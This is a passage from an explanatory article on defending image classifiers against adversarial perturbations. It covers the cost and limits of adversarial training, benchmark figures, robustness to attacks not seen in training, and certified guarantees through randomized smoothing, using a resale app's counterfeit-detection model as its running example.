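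The method needs much more computation than ordinary training because of the third step. An ordinary training step has three parts that take roughly one unit of computation each: a run forward through the network, a run back through its layers, and the calculation of the parameter changes. Each PGD step needs the first two, so ten of them take about 20 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary training step. Updating on both the clean and the altered photos adds about 6. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the total at nine times the computation of ordinary training. If the resale app's monthly retraining now takes three hours, it would take more than a day with this method.

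### How robust the best models are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It tests each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and ranks it by a lower figure if somebody has found a more damaging attack. In 2017 Mądry's group made adversarial training with PGD the standard method, and their network is still on the list. Bartoldson's group held first place for CIFAR-10 on 2 April 2026. A slightly higher result that was not on the list comes from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. All these figures are for a budget of 8/255:

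| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last two robust accuracies differ by only 126 of the 10,000 test photos, so the order could easily change under a stronger attack. The model in second place on the leaderboard would be first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%.

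On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, researchers usually allow only half the budget, 4/255. A robust Swin-L network on RobustBench's ImageNet list gets 79.7% of clean photos right and 62.3% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Does Not Entail Human-Aligned Categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures, which come from a sample of 1,000 photos and so have a sampling error of more than a percentage point. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images.

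Adversarial training has taken CIFAR-10 models from no robustness to resisting strong attacks on about three in four photos. But the remaining quarter may be enough for the counterfeiter, who can use one successful photo in every listing.

### What more data and computing can add

New photos do very little to protect an ordinarily trained model from attack, but adversarial training needs a lot of them. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained one network design on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 photos and generated images. With only real photos, accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85%. With nine generated images for every real photo, that accuracy rose to 73.77%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness takes more data than accuracy does.

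Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, attack success was only 3.2% lower for models trained on ten times as much data, and 13.4% lower for models ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully chosen images did better than others trained on far more. The models differed in many ways, so these averages can't isolate the effect of data, but they give no reason to expect that collecting more photos alone will make a model robust.

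Bartoldson's group tried to work out how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated photos of varying quality. For photos of the best possible quality, they fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training photos. A bigger network shrinks the first term and more photos shrink the second, while $E$ remains however much anyone spends. The fitted value of $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips of the time. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$.

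They then looked for the cause of the 90% limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, classified the 2,629 altered photos that had fooled the record network. By the team's criteria, 727 of these no longer showed the object on the label. Some were unrecognisable, and others clearly showed something else, such as a horse that now looked like a different animal. An attack on a robust network apparently has to change what the picture shows, and a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that in a photo 32 pixels wide.

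Without those 727 photos, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. The standard test therefore makes robust networks look somewhat worse than they are, but even after the correction, the attack succeeds on about one in five valid photos. Three raters from the research team are also too few to determine the limit of human performance.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The earlier example of a handbag's outline and surface grain shows why robustness can cost accuracy. Both features averaged +0.8 on ordinary photos, but an attack could lower them to +0.7 and −0.7. If the model gives the outline weight $a$ and the grain weight $b$, the average score of a handbag is

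$$0.8a+0.8b\ \text{ on ordinary photos},\qquad 0.7a-0.7b\ \text{ under attack}$$

In ordinary training, the model learns to use the grain because it helps on ordinary photos. Adversarial training pushes $b$ towards zero, so the model loses that help.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of clean accuracy by comparing the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.47 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 points lower on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models did better, averaging 93.65% clean accuracy, although the best ordinary model reached 99.5%.

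If the resale app lost 7.59 points, about 1,500 more of every 20,000 uploads would be misclassified. The loss might well be smaller with only four classes, since it was much larger for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 than for the ten of CIFAR-10. The company can also adjust how much weight training gives to attacks. TRADES, a widely used loss function, adds a term for errors on clean photos to a term, multiplied by $\beta$, for differences between the model's answers on clean and altered versions. Raising $\beta$ puts more emphasis on attacks, but that doesn't always make a model more robust. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

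Robust models also give less confident answers. Salvatore and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 photos classified correctly, robust models typically give their answer a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. If the app sends every photo below 80% to a human checker, the company will have to set a lower threshold before it switches to a robust model, or the checkers will receive nearly every photo.

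### Attacks that training did not include

All the robust accuracies so far are for attacks of the kind used in training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network in the usual way on brightness changes of up to 8/255. It classified 50.98% of photos correctly under that attack, but only 6.34% under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. The researchers tried 12 kinds of attack in all, including artificial snow and wood-grain patterns, and the network classified only 1.31% of the photos correctly under all 12.

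*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that very large models also gain robustness to types of attack they did not train on. But the benefit can be uneven. In experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues, fine-tuning on attacks helped a standard network handle changes in structure but not changes in colour.

Fine-tuning a model on a new kind of attack is the obvious response to it, but can weaken the model's protection against older attacks. Dai and colleagues found this even though their training program recomputed the attacks on the current model instead of using a fixed collection. They began with a network trained against changes of limited total size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, then fine-tuned it on StAdv alone, so nothing in the new training rewarded the network for keeping its old protection. Its accuracy under the old attack fell from 69.7% to 45.45%.

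Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw class scores, the numbers that it turns into probabilities. Write $z_\theta(x)$ for the list of scores. The training loss becomes

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta'\in\mathcal{S}}\lVert z_\theta(x+\delta')-z_\theta(x)\rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most

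$$M\,(r_1+r_2)+\text{a sampling error}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the average largest distances that the two attacks can move the scores, and $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. If the scores hardly move under either attack, the model can't do well against one and badly against the other. In practice, the penalty uses only the attack currently used in training, so it works to the extent that steadying the scores under that attack also steadies them under the next one.

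On CIFAR-10 that seems to have happened:

| Accuracy | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack, before fine-tuning on StAdv | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| Old attack, afterwards | 45.45% | 62.22% |
| StAdv, before fine-tuning on it | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| StAdv, afterwards | 54.50% | 61.50% |
| Clean photos, afterwards | 80.89% | 87.24% |

The third row may be the most useful for a company that doesn't know which attack will come next. The penalty gave the network considerable protection against StAdv before it had trained on any StAdv examples.

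However, the penalty was not enough for a longer series of attacks. The researchers introduced four kinds of attack one after another, fine-tuning the network each time on only the newest. Afterward, the network classified 19.2% of photos correctly under all four attacks with the penalty and 2.49% without it. When the researchers instead trained on all the known attacks each time, training more on those that caused the most errors, the results were 34.92% with the penalty and 29.44% without it. Keeping old attacks in the training mix therefore improved accuracy more than the penalty did.

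Training a new network on all four attacks at once did slightly better, at 37.44%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole series of updates. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues say that each update was more than three times as fast as training from scratch. On the other two datasets they tried, training from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

Last year's 500 photos should therefore stay in the app's training set when new ones arrive. If the company uses adversarial training, the program should keep generating every kind of attack it has encountered before.

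### New phones can change robust accuracy

If the company does all this, measures a robust accuracy of 60%, and repeats the same training next autumn on photos from new phones, the new figure may be quite different. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, pushed the pixel values in all the CIFAR-10 training and test photos towards black or white. People could still recognise the objects, and ordinary training gave almost the same clean accuracy up to quite strong changes.

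The results of adversarial training varied when researchers altered the photos' pixel values. As they pushed the values further from middle grey, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the same networks' clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pulling the values towards middle grey lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Brightening or darkening the photos also changed robust accuracy considerably.

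This may be partly because the budget stays the same while the differences between pixels grow. At the setting that gave 79.7%, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes about 0.09 and one of 0.6 becomes about 0.91. The difference between them grows from 0.2 to 0.82, so a change of 8/255 matters less. But this can't be the full explanation, because Ding and colleagues made sets of handwritten digits with the same average distance between classes and still found different levels of robustness.

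A phone that produces flatter contrast could therefore make the app less robust, even if the company trains it the same way and clean accuracy looks fine. The company has to recompute the attack after every retraining, including routine ones.

### Whether robust models see what people see

If adversarial training made models classify images as people do, resistance to small changes might extend to attacks nobody has thought of. Reznik and colleagues tested whether four robust ImageNet classifiers do this. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one model classified as a lion and the other as a golden retriever. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, and collected judgments on 1,008 pictures.

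Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another model. The average had to be 50%, however good the models were, because people had to pick one of two conflicting answers and exactly one model matched each choice. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous.

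A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be hard for robust models, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photos. But an attacker can also choose hard pictures. For example, a counterfeiter might stage a handbag in an odd setting to find a case where the model and the buyer disagree.

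### What a certified guarantee covers

Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack can fall when somebody finds a better attack, but a certified guarantee can't, because it is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the model's answer. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. The system makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all the copies and gives the most common answer.

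Suppose a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gets the answer "handbag". If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the photo, the noisy copies shift by $\delta$ too, but most of them remain in places where noisy copies of the original could also have landed. The share that still gets "handbag" is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so "handbag" keeps its majority, as long as

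$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to the nearest error when a model's boundary is flat. Here it holds for a boundary of any shape, because it applies to the majority vote over the copies rather than the model's answer on a single copy.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=99\%$, the guarantee covers any change up to a size of 0.58. If the attacker spreads that evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photo, each value can change by about 2.7/255. In a photo 224 pixels square, each value can change by about 0.4/255, less than half a brightness level. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 photo has a size of 1.74, well outside the guarantee.

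The system can only estimate $p$ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a size of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the certified size grows only to 0.95. More noise allows larger guarantees but makes the photos harder to classify, so the underlying network usually has to train on noisy photos.

Other methods guarantee robustness by calculating limits on a network's output. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, but a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The guarantees can be much stronger on simpler images. Ding and colleagues used such a method on handwritten digits with every pixel rounded to black or white, and obtained 97.65% clean accuracy and a proven error under attack of at most 3%. On the original greyscale digits, the same method could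 only guarantee an error of at most 37.7%.

A guarantee means that the answer won't change, but the answer can still be wrong. If the app files an unaltered handbag as a bottle, smoothing may certify "bottle". The proof also covers only changes up to the certified size, so it doesn't apply when the seller crops the photo or swaps the background. And it holds for only one version of the model, so the company has to run the noisy copies again after every retraining.
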